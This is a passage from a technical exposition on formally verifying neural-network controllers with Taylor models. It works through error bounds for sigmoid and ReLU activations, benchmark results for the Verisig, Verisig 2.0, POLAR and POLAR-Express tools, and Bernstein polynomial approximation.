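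If the range shrinks to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, $r^3$ and the error bound both fall by a factor of 8, which brings the bound to about $0.0026$. Tanh is much harder to approximate on the same range. Its third derivative at zero is $-2$, 16 times that of the sigmoid, and its second-order polynomial, $z$, has an error bound of $\tfrac13$ on $[-1, 1]$.

Raising the order also reduces the error, but only if the neuron's range is small enough. On $[-1, 1]$, the sigmoid's Taylor polynomials of orders 1, 3 and 5 have true errors of about $0.019$, $0.0019$ and $0.0002$. On $[-4, 4]$ their errors are about $0.5$, $0.8$ and $1.3$, so each increase in order makes the approximation worse. The Taylor series of the sigmoid about zero converges only for $|z| < \pi$, and that of tanh only for $|z| < \pi/2$, so Ivanov and colleagues' claim that a high enough order can achieve whatever error the user wants holds only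 on small enough ranges. When a neuron's range is too wide, the tool has to narrow it, usually by splitting the initial set.

The tool also needs reliable bounds on the derivatives at every neuron. Ivanov and colleagues compute the coefficients of the derivative formulas in advance, and the program looks them up. They find the extreme values of a derivative on an interval by checking its local maxima and minima and the two endpoints. The positions of these maxima and minima have exact formulas up to the fourth derivative, and for higher orders they use a conservative numerical bound.

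### One complete neuron

Suppose that a neuron receives two inputs with the Taylor models

$$y_1 = x \pm 0.01, \qquad y_2 = x^2 \pm 0.02, \qquad x \in [-1, 1],$$

and computes $\sigma(0.4y_1 + 0.1y_2 - 0.05)$. The order is 2. The weighted sum has the Taylor model

$$z = -0.05 + 0.4x + 0.1x^2 \pm 0.006,$$

where the remainder is $0.4 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.02$. Bounding the polynomial term by term gives $[-0.45, 0.45]$, and with the remainder $z$ lies in $[-0.456, 0.456]$. The midpoint is zero, so the Taylor polynomial is again $0.5 + 0.25z$. Its error is at most $0.125 \times 0.456^3/6 \approx 0.0020$.

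Substituting the Taylor model of $z$ gives

$$0.5 + 0.25(-0.05 + 0.4x + 0.1x^2) = 0.4875 + 0.1x + 0.025x^2.$$

The incoming remainder shrinks to $0.25 \times 0.006 = 0.0015$, and adding the sigmoid's error gives a total of $\pm 0.0035$. This is close to the smallest possible remainder for this polynomial. At $x = 1$, the input errors can lower $z$ to $0.444$, where the neuron outputs about $0.6092$, which is $0.0033$ below the polynomial's value of $0.6125$. A range enclosure of the same neuron is $[0.388, 0.612]$, about 32 times as wide as the band around the polynomial.

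Bounding the weighted sum's polynomial term by term loses some precision, since the polynomial never falls below $-0.35$. With the exact range, the sigmoid's error bound would be about $0.0014$ instead of $0.0020$.

This neuron is unusually simple because its range is centred on zero, where the sigmoid has no quadratic term. Otherwise the composition involves squaring a Taylor model. If $q$ and $J$ now stand for the neuron's own polynomial and remainder, and $e$ is the unknown error in $J$, the second-order polynomial becomes

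$$\sigma(c) + \sigma'(c)\,(q - c + e) + \tfrac12\sigma''(c)\,(q - c + e)^2.$$

The product rule takes care of the square, and the terms above degree 2 go into the remainder.

An example from Ivanov and colleagues has this form. A measurement $y = x_1 + 2x_1^2 + 3x_2^2 - 0.4x_1x_2 \pm 0.01$, with $x_1$ in $[0, 0.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-0.1, 0.5]$, enters the neuron $\sigma(0.2y + 0.1)$. Interval bounds place the weighted sum in $[0.094, 0.2768]$, with midpoint $c = 0.1854$. On this narrow range, the second-order polynomial for the sigmoid is accurate to about $\pm 0.000016$. (The error interval in the article lies wholly below zero. That must be a slip, since the error is zero at $c$ and changes sign there.) Carrying out the composition gives roughly

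$$0.5250 + 0.0500x_1 + 0.0995x_1^2 + 0.1499x_2^2 - 0.0200x_1x_2$$

with a remainder of $[-0.001, 0.0006]$. About $\pm 0.0005$ of this comes from the measurement's own remainder, and up to $0.00035$ from the cubic and quartic terms that the tool drops. The sigmoid's approximation error hardly matters. A higher-order polynomial for the sigmoid would be of little use here unless the tool also kept more terms in the composition.

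### From differential equations to Taylor polynomials

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, who developed this method, first enclosed the sigmoid less directly, in *Verisig* (2019). At the time, most tools for checking networks in isolation were built for ReLU and relied on its two straight pieces. They could not handle most nonlinear plants, while tools such as Flow\* could handle the plants but not the networks. *Verisig* therefore described a sigmoid network in a form that the plant tools could handle.

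They started from the equation $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$. For a fixed input $z$, let $g(t) = \sigma(tz)$. Then $g(0) = 0.5$, $g(1) = \sigma(z)$, and in between

$$\dot{g} = z\,g\,(1-g).$$

Software that encloses the solutions of differential equations can therefore compute a sigmoid by starting at $0.5$ and following this equation for one unit of artificial time. Tanh satisfies a similar equation, $\tanh' = 1 - \tanh^2$.

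In Verisig, each layer becomes one mode of a hybrid system, and each neuron follows a differential equation in an artificial time variable. When this time reaches 1, the system switches to the next mode, applies the next weights and biases, and resets the neurons to $0.5$. Plant time does not advance during this process. A network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons becomes a hybrid system with $L+1$ modes and $2N$ state variables, not counting the clock and the output. The conversion is exact, so all the overestimation comes from Flow\*, which analyses the network and plant as one system.

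Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on two control problems. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. It earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses some for using the engine. The task was to prove that it scores at least 90 from every starting position in $[-0.6, -0.4]$. They split this interval into 13 pieces and proved the property on 12 of them, taking 465 to 1,424 seconds for each and about three hours in total. The proof failed on $[-0.6, -0.59]$, where the property is false, since a simulation from $-0.6$ scored only 88.

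The other problem involved a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 control steps. The proof took 16 pieces and about seven and a half hours in total.

Verisig was slow because it had to solve a set of differential equations for every layer at every control step, even though the functions it was evaluating had known formulas. Ivanov and colleagues noted in the 2019 paper that an expressive but quickly computed description of the sigmoid's values would make solving these equations unnecessary. In their 2020 journal article, they used Taylor polynomials with worst-case error bounds as that description. Each layer became a single jump, and the rest of the hybrid system stayed the same.

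Most pieces of Mountain Car then took about half a minute instead of more than ten. The gain was smaller for the quadrotor, where the plant accounts for more of the computation. The article also covered two harder problems:

- For adaptive cruise control, with a controller of three hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons, they split the lead car's starting positions into 20 pieces. Each took about 25 minutes with Taylor polynomials and more than nine hours with the original method.
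- A small racing car had to turn a corner in a hallway without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. Its controller had two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons and received 21 laser distance readings. The initial set had 40 pieces, each of which took less than an hour, whereas the original method needed more than a day for some of them.

The new method was also more precise. When Ivanov and colleagues applied both versions to networks in isolation, the Taylor polynomials left much smaller remainders than the integration. The running time of both versions grew linearly with the number of layers, but faster than linearly with the number of neurons per layer.

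### What Verisig 2.0 could verify

A year later the group rebuilt the tool as *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues). They kept the layer-by-layer method and added preconditioning and shrink wrapping, two techniques that slow the growth of remainders. They also divided the work among processor cores, which is easy because the neurons in a layer do not depend on one another.

Ivanov and colleagues tested 17 controllers on ten benchmarks, and Verisig 2.0 proved the required property for 16 of them. The exception was a tanh controller with two layers of 20 neurons. Verisig 2.0 verified a sigmoid controller of the same size for the same plant in six seconds. The larger derivatives of tanh may have contributed to the failure, but the two controllers also have different weights. The table gives some of their measured times, with the 2020 version for comparison.

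| Benchmark | Hidden layers | 2020 version | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 sigmoid | 33 s | 52 s | 48 s |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 sigmoid | not proved | 4,311 s | 1,241 s |
| B5 (three state variables) | 3 × 100 sigmoid | 1,063 s | 196 s | 51 s |
| TORA | 3 × 20 sigmoid | 136 s | 83 s | 50 s |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20 tanh | not proved | 1,512 s | 529 s |
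| Quadrotor | 2 × 20 tanh | 703 s | 697 s | 636 s |
| Racing car | 2 × 64 tanh | 52,021 s | 3,654 s | 3,411 s |

Extra cores help most with wide networks. Using 40 cores cut the time for the controller with two layers of 200 neurons by a factor of about three and a half, but cut the time for the quadrotor by less than a tenth. Ivanov and colleagues also found that remainders grew much faster in larger networks, though they caution that this growth also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets.

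These times are for smaller tasks than the full benchmarks. The cruise-control result covers one of the 20 pieces of the initial set and a narrow target region, which is why the 2020 version could fail here even though it proved the safe distance in the earlier article. For the racing car, the 2020 version took over 14 hours, but it took less than an hour per piece in the journal article. The initial set listed for 2021 includes uncertainty in the car's speed as well as its position, so the two times may not be comparable.

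Verisig 2.0 accepts only fully connected networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. In the preprint of the Verisig paper, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) had already proposed getting around this limit by approximating other kinds of networks with sigmoid networks, with a proven error bound. Ivanov and colleagues end their 2020 article by suggesting replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as Swish, $z\,\sigma(z)$, and applying Taylor models to that.

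For the result to hold for the original controller, the tool would have to add the difference between ReLU and its replacement to each neuron's remainder. For Swish this difference can be as large as $0.28$. The steeper version $z\,\sigma(10z)$ reduces it to $0.028$, but its second derivative at zero is ten times as large, so the Taylor polynomial is accurate only on a much narrower range.

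## Why the derivative-based remainder fails for ReLU

Many ReLU neurons need no approximation, smooth or otherwise. ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so a tool has to approximate a neuron only when its input can be either negative or positive.

### Three cases for a neuron's range

Suppose that the weighted sum $z$ entering a ReLU neuron lies in $[a, b]$. In POLAR-Express, Wang and colleagues treat three cases separately:

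- If $a \ge 0$, ReLU returns its input unchanged, and $(z, [0,0])$ is an exact Taylor model.
- If $b \le 0$, ReLU returns zero, and $(0, [0,0])$ is an exact Taylor model.
- If $a < 0 < b$, the neuron is unstable, and every Taylor model of it has a remainder of positive width.

Raising the polynomial's order does not solve the problem when the input interval has ReLU's kink in its interior. ReLU is constant to the left of the kink, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so no polynomial can match ReLU on both sides.

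Stable neurons are easier to handle with ReLU than with sigmoid. When $a \ge 0$, the neuron passes on the Taylor model of $z$ unchanged, so the tool truncates nothing and the remainder does not grow. When $b \le 0$, the output is exactly zero, with no remainder. If every neuron is stable during a control step, the controller is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant, and only the weights can enlarge the remainders.

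The tool has to prove that a neuron is stable, and a loose range bound can prevent this. Take a neuron with

$$z = 0.35 + 0.4x + 0.1x^2 \pm 0.006, \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The polynomial increases with $x$ and never falls below $0.05$, so $z$ is at least $0.044$ and the neuron is stable. But bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of $0.35 - 0.4 - 0.006 = -0.056$. A tool that uses this bound treats the neuron as unstable and adds an approximation error for a kink that $z$ never reaches. The result is sound but looser than necessary.

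### What happens when a tool ignores the kink

A program can apply the procedure for smooth activations to an unstable neuron without noticing anything wrong. Let the range be $[-1, 2]$, with midpoint $0.5$. At the midpoint ReLU has value $0.5$ and slope $1$, so the first-order Taylor polynomial is

$$p(z) = 0.5 + 1 \cdot (z - 0.5) = z.$$

The error bound uses the largest second derivative on the range. ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the computed remainder is zero, which would mean that ReLU equals $z$ on all of $[-1, 2]$. But at $z = -1$, ReLU is $0$ and the polynomial is $-1$, an error of $1$. Raising the order does not help, because the higher derivatives are also zero wherever they exist.

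Such a mistake is worse than a loose enclosure, because it can lead to a false proof. Suppose $u$ is the neuron's output and the next state is $z - u$. The tool computes a next state of exactly zero for every starting point, although the true next state from $z = -1$ is $-1$. If every state below $-0.5$ is unsafe, the tool certifies an unsafe system as safe.

The calculation is also wrong on other ranges. On $[-2, 1]$ the midpoint is $-0.5$, and the calculation returns the polynomial $0$ with remainder $0$, although the neuron's output can reach $1$. On $[-1, 1]$ the midpoint is at the kink, where ReLU has no slope. Training software usually sets the slope there to $0$ by convention, and a verifier that did the same would again return $0$ with remainder $0$.

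The calculation fails because Taylor's theorem does not apply across the kink, where even the mean value theorem does not hold. For example, ReLU rises from $0$ to $0.5$ between $-1$ and $0.5$, so its average slope is $\tfrac13$, but its derivative is either $0$ or $1$ wherever it exists.

A correct remainder for the same polynomial is easy to find directly. To the right of zero, $p(z) = z$ is exact, and to the left it is too low by $|z|$. On $[-1, 2]$ the error therefore lies in $[0, 1]$, and $(z, [0, 1])$ is a valid Taylor model. A flatter line does better:

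$$\text{ReLU}(z) \in \tfrac23 z + \tfrac13 + \left[-\tfrac13, \tfrac13\right] \quad \text{for } z \in [-1, 2].$$

The error of this line reaches its maximum at both ends of the range and at the kink, and no other line has a smaller maximum error. For a general unstable range $[a, b]$, the best line has slope $b/(b-a)$ and a maximum error of $|a|\,b/(2(b-a))$. Both calculations use only the formula for ReLU on each side of zero, not a derivative.

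### What remains of the method

Published accounts differ on how much of the Taylor model approach this failure rules out. In the ReachNN paper, Huang and colleagues reject Taylor models as a way of approximating a controller. They write that the validity of Taylor models depends on differentiability, so they cannot handle ReLU networks, and that Taylor models have no theoretical upper bound on the error.

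Taken literally, the first reason contradicts the rest of the paper, which encloses ReLU controllers with a Bernstein polynomial plus an interval and calls the result a Taylor model. Constructing the Bernstein polynomial requires only function values, not derivatives. The objection therefore holds only under the strict definition of a Taylor model.

Their second reason is wrong for smooth activations, since Taylor's theorem gives such a bound, as the sigmoid example showed. The reason is stronger for a Taylor expansion of a whole network, whose derivatives are much harder to bound. For Bernstein polynomials, Huang and colleagues can compute an error bound in advance from the network's Lipschitz constant.

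The POLAR paper, by Huang and colleagues, makes the narrower claim that basic Taylor model arithmetic "cannot produce the polynomial" for ReLU. This is not quite right. In the example on $[-1, 2]$, the expansion produces the polynomial $z$, and a valid remainder for it exists, but the derivative-based remainder fails. The expansion gives no polynomial only when the midpoint is exactly zero. In practice POLAR avoids both problems by using Taylor expansion only when the activation is differentiable over the neuron's whole range.

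Wang and colleagues give the most accurate account. Their definition allows any polynomial, and their survey of tools supports this view. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express both represent the controller with Taylor models, but of the two, only Verisig 2.0 requires differentiable activations. RINO, which uses interval Taylor series, also requires them. CORA and JuliaReach represent the network in other ways and accept any continuous activation. The restriction therefore comes from how a tool approximates the activation, which a designer can change without changing the rest of the tool.

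In the layer-by-layer procedure, derivatives enter at only two points, when the tool chooses a polynomial for the activation and when it bounds that polynomial's error. The weighted sums, the range bounds and the composition work as before. To see this, take the neuron from the sigmoid example,

$$z = -0.05 + 0.4x + 0.1x^2 \pm 0.006, \qquad x \in [-1, 1],$$

and replace its sigmoid by ReLU. The tool has already found that $z$ lies in $[-0.456, 0.456]$, so the neuron is unstable. On this range the best line is $0.5z + 0.114$, with an error of at most $0.114$. Substituting the Taylor model of $z$ gives

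$$0.089 + 0.2x + 0.05x^2 \pm 0.117,$$

where $0.003$ of the remainder comes from the input and the rest from the kink. This is a valid Taylor model of the neuron's output, and the next layer can use it like any other. Its remainder is more than 30 times the $\pm 0.0035$ of the sigmoid neuron.

The calculation for the plant also remains valid with a ReLU controller. Once the controller has acted, the flowmap $\varphi(x_0, t)$ can have kinks as a function of $x_0$, because neighbouring starting points may put a neuron on different sides of zero. Under the strict definition, the flowmap then has no Taylor model. But the Picard operator integrates over time and never differentiates with respect to $x_0$. During a control step, each starting state has one constant input, somewhere in $p_u(x_0) + I_u$, and the remainder check applies to each starting state separately.

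### How small the remainder can be

Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded box as closely as one likes, by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which Huang and colleagues cite in the ReachNN paper. ReLU is continuous, so it has Taylor models with arbitrarily small remainders, but making the remainder small can require a high-order polynomial.

Let $E_n(r)$ be the smallest maximum error that a polynomial of degree at most $n$ can achieve for ReLU on $[-r, r]$. For any positive $r$,

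$$\text{ReLU}(rx) = r\,\text{ReLU}(x),$$

so magnifying the graph around the kink leaves its shape unchanged. If a polynomial $p$ has error $E$ on $[-1, 1]$, then $r\,p(z/r)$ has the same degree and error $rE$ on $[-r, r]$. The same argument works in the other direction, and so

$$E_n(r) = r\,E_n(1).$$

*Extremal Polynomials and Entire Functions of Exponential Type* (Revers, 2018) gives the corresponding identity for powers of $|x|$, which Sergei Bernstein used in his work on polynomial approximation. Halving the range only halves the best error, whatever the order, whereas for smooth functions a higher order makes the error shrink faster as the range narrows.

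The value of $E_n(1)$ follows from results on the absolute value, because

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 |x|.$$

The term $\tfrac12 x$ is already a polynomial, so for $n \ge 1$ the best error for ReLU is exactly half the best error for $|x|$. At degree 2 the best polynomial is

$$p(x) = \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 x^2,$$

with a maximum error of $\tfrac1{16}$. At $x = -1, -\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12, 1$ the polynomial is alternately too high and too low by exactly this amount. If another polynomial had a smaller maximum error, its difference from $p$ would change sign between each pair of neighbouring points. That makes four sign changes and hence four zeros, whereas a nonzero polynomial of degree 3 has at most three. No quadratic is better than $p$, and no cubic either.

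Higher degrees bring only slow improvement. In 1914 Bernstein proved that the best error for $|x|$ on $[-1, 1]$, multiplied by the even degree $2n$, approaches a constant $\beta$ between $0.278$ and $0.286$. He noticed that $\beta$ was close to $1/(2\sqrt{\pi}) \approx 0.2821$, and the question whether the two were equal became the Bernstein conjecture. Varga and Carpenter (1986), in *On a conjecture of S. Bernstein in approximation theory*, showed that they are not, and estimated $\beta$ to about 50 decimal places. It is roughly $0.2802$. The best error for ReLU at a large even degree $n$ is therefore about

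$$\frac{0.14}{n}.$$

Approximating ReLU to within $0.001$ on $[-1, 1]$ requires a polynomial of degree about 140. A polynomial of that degree in the six state variables of the cruise-control benchmark can have about 12 billion coefficients. For the sigmoid, order 5 is enough on the same range.

The next table compares the smallest possible errors for ReLU on $[-r, r]$ with the derivative-based bound for the sigmoid's second-order Taylor polynomial about zero.

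| $r$ | ReLU, best line | ReLU, best quadratic or cubic | ReLU, best quartic | Sigmoid, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.0026 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.0085 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0063 | 0.0034 | 0.00002 |

On the widest range, the best quartic for ReLU is not much worse than the quadratic for the sigmoid. The gap widens as the range shrinks, so a tool that splits its initial set gains much less precision at each unstable ReLU neuron than at a sigmoid neuron. Splitting helps ReLU networks in a different way, by making many neurons stable on the smaller sets, where they need no approximation.

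For an unstable range that is not centred on zero, the error depends mainly on the distance $m$ from the kink to the nearer end. The range contains $[-m, m]$, so the error is at least $m\,E_n(1)$, and the best line keeps it below $m/2$. A neuron whose range only just crosses zero therefore adds little error. On $[-0.01, 1]$, for example, a line is accurate to within $0.005$.

A better polynomial for ReLU does not always give a better Taylor model after composition. For the neuron in the previous example, with $r = 0.456$, the best quadratic is about $0.0285 + 0.5z + 1.096z^2$, and its error is a quarter of the line's. Squaring the neuron's polynomial produces terms in $x^3$ and $x^4$. If the tool works at order 4, it keeps these terms, and the remainder falls from $\pm 0.117$ with the line to about $\pm 0.0375$ with the quadratic. At order 2, it must move them into the remainder, which becomes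 about $[-0.125, 0.136]$, slightly wider than with the line.

The lower limits apply when a tool approximates a single neuron by a single polynomial. Kinks can cancel across a network. For example, $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z)$ equals $z$ exactly, although each term has a kink. If a tool encloses the two neurons separately on $[-1, 1]$ by their best quadratics, the polynomials combine to give $z$, but the remainders add up to $\pm\tfrac18$. Approximating the whole controller at once could avoid this added error, but if the controller itself has a kink, the approximation error would still shrink slowly as the degree increases.

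### Splitting at the kink

Using a separate polynomial on each side of zero removes the approximation error. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, do this for polyhedra, which are sets with flat faces. A layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible sign patterns, each specifying which weighted sums are positive. For each pattern, their method cuts the input polyhedron down to the points that produce that pattern, sets the inactive neurons to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The layer's output is a union of polyhedra, each of which goes into the next layer.

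The method computes the exact set of outputs rather than an enclosure, so it can also prove that a network has an unsafe output. However, it analyses the network in isolation, and a nonlinear plant would curve the flat faces of that set.

Stable neurons need no split, so the number of cases is at most $2^u$ for $u$ unstable neurons. For the 100 neurons of the cruise controller, that could be as many as $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Many patterns never occur, because the neurons all depend on the same few inputs. In the first layer, each of the 20 neurons switches on a flat surface in the five-dimensional space of network inputs, and 20 such surfaces divide the space into at most

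$$\binom{20}{0} + \binom{20}{1} + \dots + \binom{20}{5} = 21{,}700$$

regions, compared with $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ conceivable patterns. Even this smaller number is far too large to repeat at every control step. If each case starts the next step as a separate set, just two cases per step grow to about $10^{15}$ sets over 50 steps. Merging them limits the number but brings back overestimation.

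Splitting an unstable neuron is also difficult with Taylor models, because it requires restricting the initial states to $z \ge 0$ in one case and $z \le 0$ in the other. A Taylor model's domain is a box, and cutting a box along $z = 0$ rarely leaves two boxes. Wang and colleagues note that Taylor models are not closed under intersection with sets defined by polynomial inequalities. They use domain contraction, which replaces the cut domain with a box that contains it but is smaller than the original, and keep the original polynomials and remainders on that box. In POLAR-Express they apply this to the processing steps before and after the network, for example when a rule limits commands to those the machine can carry out. For the ReLU neurons inside the network, they use polynomial approximations instead.

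How much contraction helps depends on the direction of the cut. Let the domain be the square $[-1, 1]^2$, with variables $x_1$ and $x_2$:

- If $z = x_1$, the case $z \ge 0$ has the domain $[0, 1] \times [-1, 1]$, and contraction loses nothing.
- If $z = x_1 + 0.2x_2$, the same case allows $x_1$ to be as low as $-0.2$, so the smallest box is $[-0.2, 1] \times [-1, 1]$. It contains some points with negative $z$.
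- If $z = x_1 + x_2$, the case $z \ge 0$ is a triangle with corners at $(-1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The smallest box around it is the whole square.

For the diagonal cut, the tool does twice the work and excludes no states. In the case $z \ge 0$ it sets the output to $z$, but $z$ goes down to $-2$ on the full square, so the enclosure contains negative outputs that ReLU never produces. The result is sound because each true state appears in at least one case. Remainders make the cases overlap further. If $z = x_1 \pm 0.01$, the tool must keep all points with $x_1 \ge -0.01$ in one case and all those with $x_1 \le 0.01$ in the other.

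Dividing the square into smaller squares works better for the diagonal cut. On a 10-by-10 grid, $x_1 + x_2$ takes both signs in only ten of the 100 small squares, and the neuron is stable in the other 90. In each of those ten, $z$ lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$ and the best quadratic has an error of $0.0125$, compared with $0.125$ for the whole square. But dividing the ranges of six state variables the same way produces a million boxes.

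### Smoothing the kink

A tool can also smooth ReLU, as Ivanov and colleagues suggested doing with Swish. Another common choice is softplus:

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the sharpness of softplus, not Bernstein's constant. Softplus lies above ReLU everywhere and approaches it as $\beta$ grows. The gap is widest at the kink, where it equals $\ln 2/\beta$, so the tool needs $\beta \approx 69$ to keep the gap within $0.01$.

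The Taylor series of such a sharp function is of little use except very close to zero. Softplus is smooth on the real line, but in the complex plane it has singularities where $e^{\beta z} = -1$, and the nearest to the origin are at $\pm i\pi/\beta$. The series about zero therefore converges only within a distance of $\pi/\beta$, about $0.045$ for $\beta = 69$. On $[-1, 1]$ the second-order Taylor polynomial is approximately $0.01 + 0.5z + 8.7z^2$. At $z = 1$ this polynomial exceeds $9$, while softplus is close to $1$.

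On narrow ranges the method works but has no advantage over approximating ReLU directly. On $[-0.049, 0.049]$ the derivative-based error bound for the second-order polynomial is about $0.01$. The difference between softplus and ReLU lies in $[0, 0.01]$, which adds $\pm 0.005$ once the tool shifts the polynomial by half the maximum difference. The total remainder is then about $\pm 0.015$. The best straight line for ReLU on this range has a smaller error, about $0.012$.

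A gentler curve allows a wider range but has a larger gap. On $[-1, 1]$ with $\beta = 4$, the second-order Taylor polynomial of softplus is

$$0.173 + 0.5z + 0.5z^2,$$

which differs from the best quadratic for ReLU only in its constant term. With the right constant its error would be $\tfrac1{16}$, or about $0.063$. The derivative-based bound on the distance from softplus is $\tfrac13$, and half the gap adds another $0.087$, so the tool arrives at a remainder of $\pm 0.42$ for a polynomial that deserves one about seven times smaller. Comparing the polynomial with ReLU directly avoids this loss.

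Approximating ReLU by a smooth function, and then that function by a polynomial, cannot bring the total error below the limit for polynomials. If the polynomial is within $e_1$ of the smooth function, and the smooth function is within $e_2$ of ReLU, then the polynomial is within $e_1 + e_2$ of ReLU. On $[-r, r]$, $e_1 + e_2$ is therefore at least $E_n(r)$ for any smooth function. The same argument applies to Swish.

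Engineers who can retrain the controller can avoid the gap between ReLU and its smooth replacement by using a smooth activation from the start. The proof then covers the new controller, not the original ReLU network.

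## Replacing each ReLU by a Bernstein polynomial

The best polynomial for an unstable ReLU neuron depends on where zero lies in the neuron's input range, which varies across neurons and control steps. With the cruise controller's 100 neurons and 50 control steps, a tool may need up to 5,000 different approximations. It therefore needs a fast method that works on any range and gives a guaranteed error bound. POLAR and POLAR-Express use Bernstein polynomials, which can be built from the function's values alone.

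### A polynomial built from function values

Let $f$ be a function on $[a, b]$. To build its Bernstein polynomial of order $k$, divide the interval into $k$ equal parts and evaluate $f$ at the $k+1$ points $x_i = a + i(b-a)/k$. Then, with $t = (x-a)/(b-a)$,

$$p_k(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} f(x_i)\binom{k}{i}t^i(1-t)^{k-i}.$$

Each value $f(x_i)$ is multiplied by the probability of getting $i$ heads in $k$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $t$. These probabilities add up to 1, so $p_k(x)$ is a weighted average of the sampled values. With the same weights, the points $x_i$ have mean $x$ and standard deviation at most $(b-a)/(2\sqrt{k})$. The polynomial therefore replaces $f(x)$ with an average of $f$ over points scattered around $x$.

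As $k$ grows, the weight concentrates near $x$. If $f$ is continuous, its values there are close to $f(x)$, and so is their average. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the error is at most $L(b-a)/(2\sqrt{k})$. The argument doesn't require $f$ to be differentiable, so it also applies to functions with kinks.

For ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ at order 2, the sample points are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, with values $0$, $0$ and $1$. The Bernstein polynomial is

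$$p_2(x) = \tfrac14(1+x)^2.$$

The polynomial $p_2$ agrees with ReLU at both ends of the range but not at the middle sample point, $x = 0$. The sample at $x = 1$ has weight $\tfrac14$ there, so $p_2(0) = \tfrac14$ instead of $0$.

The slope of the polynomial has a similar formula. Let $s_i$ be the slope of the straight line between neighbouring samples, from $(x_i, f(x_i))$ to $(x_{i+1}, f(x_{i+1}))$. Then

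$$p_k'(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} s_i\binom{k-1}{i}t^i(1-t)^{k-1-i},$$

which is a weighted average of the $s_i$. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$, no $s_i$ exceeds $L$ in size, so $L$ is also a Lipschitz constant of the polynomial. Both of the error bounds below depend on this formula.

### A remainder from sample points

The bound $L(b-a)/(2\sqrt{k})$ is too pessimistic for most functions. Huang and colleagues compute a better one in POLAR by measuring the error at $m$ points. They cut the range into $m$ equal segments with midpoints $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and use the remainder $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ with

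$$\varepsilon = \max_{s}\,\big|p_k(c_s) - f(c_s)\big| + L\,\frac{b-a}{m}.$$

This bound is guaranteed even though it relies on samples. Any point $x$ in the range is within $(b-a)/(2m)$ of some midpoint $c_s$. Between $c_s$ and $x$, the function changes by at most $L(b-a)/(2m)$, and so does the polynomial, because it has the same Lipschitz constant. The error at $x$ therefore exceeds the error at $c_s$ by at most the sum of these changes, $L(b-a)/m$.

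The method works for any activation with a known Lipschitz constant, but its remainder is wider than necessary for ReLU. For the order-2 polynomial on $[-1, 1]$, ten samples give a remainder of about $\pm 0.40$ and 100 samples give $\pm 0.265$. More samples can't bring it below $\pm 0.25$, because the polynomial is too high by $0.25$ at zero and the remainder is symmetric, even though the polynomial is never too low.

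### The sharper rule for ReLU

Huang and colleagues describe a better rule in the later version of their paper. They first used it in POLAR's entry to the 2022 round of the yearly tool competition. POLAR-Express uses the same rule. For an unstable neuron with range $[a, b]$, the tool computes the Bernstein polynomial $p$ of ReLU, evaluates it at zero, and returns the Taylor model

$$\Big(p - \tfrac12 p(0),\ \big[-\tfrac12 p(0),\ \tfrac12 p(0)\big]\Big).$$

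The proof has two parts. The first shows that $p$ is never below ReLU. Because ReLU is convex, a weighted average of its values at several points is at least its value at the weighted average of those points. Here $p(x)$ is the average of the values and $x$ is the average of the points, so $p(x) \ge \text{ReLU}(x)$.

Second, the gap $p - \text{ReLU}$ is largest at zero, where it equals $p(0)$. The slopes $s_i$ between neighbouring samples of ReLU all lie between 0 and 1, so the slope of $p$ does too. To the left of zero, ReLU is 0, so the gap is $p$ itself, which starts at 0 when $x = a$ and cannot decrease. To the right of zero, the gap is $p(x) - x$. Its slope is at most $1 - 1 = 0$, so it cannot increase, and it ends at 0 when $x = b$.

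ReLU thus lies in $p + [-p(0), 0]$, and shifting the polynomial down by half of $p(0)$ centres the interval on 0. No narrower remainder is possible for this polynomial, because the gap is 0 at the ends of the range and $p(0)$ at the kink. The tool also saves time because it evaluates the polynomial once instead of at $m$ points.

At order 1, $p$ is the straight line from $(a, 0)$ to $(b, b)$, and shifting it down by half of $p(0)$ gives the best line for that range.

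Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a benchmark with three state variables and a ReLU controller, using the same settings for both tools. POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds and produced tighter flowpipes than POLAR, which took 7.1 seconds. POLAR-Express can also split the work on each layer among several threads, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether this feature was on, so the new rule may account for only part of the difference in time. The tighter flowpipes are due to the rule, since using threads does not change the result.

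### What a higher order gains

The table gives the result of the rule on $[-1, 1]$. For a range $[-r, r]$, multiply the remainder by $r$.

| Order | Bernstein polynomial of ReLU | $p(0)$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\tfrac12(1+x)$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\pm\tfrac14$ |
| 2 | $\tfrac14(1+x)^2$ | $\tfrac14$ | $\pm\tfrac18$ |
| 3 | $\tfrac14(1+x)^2$ | $\tfrac14$ | $\pm\tfrac18$ |
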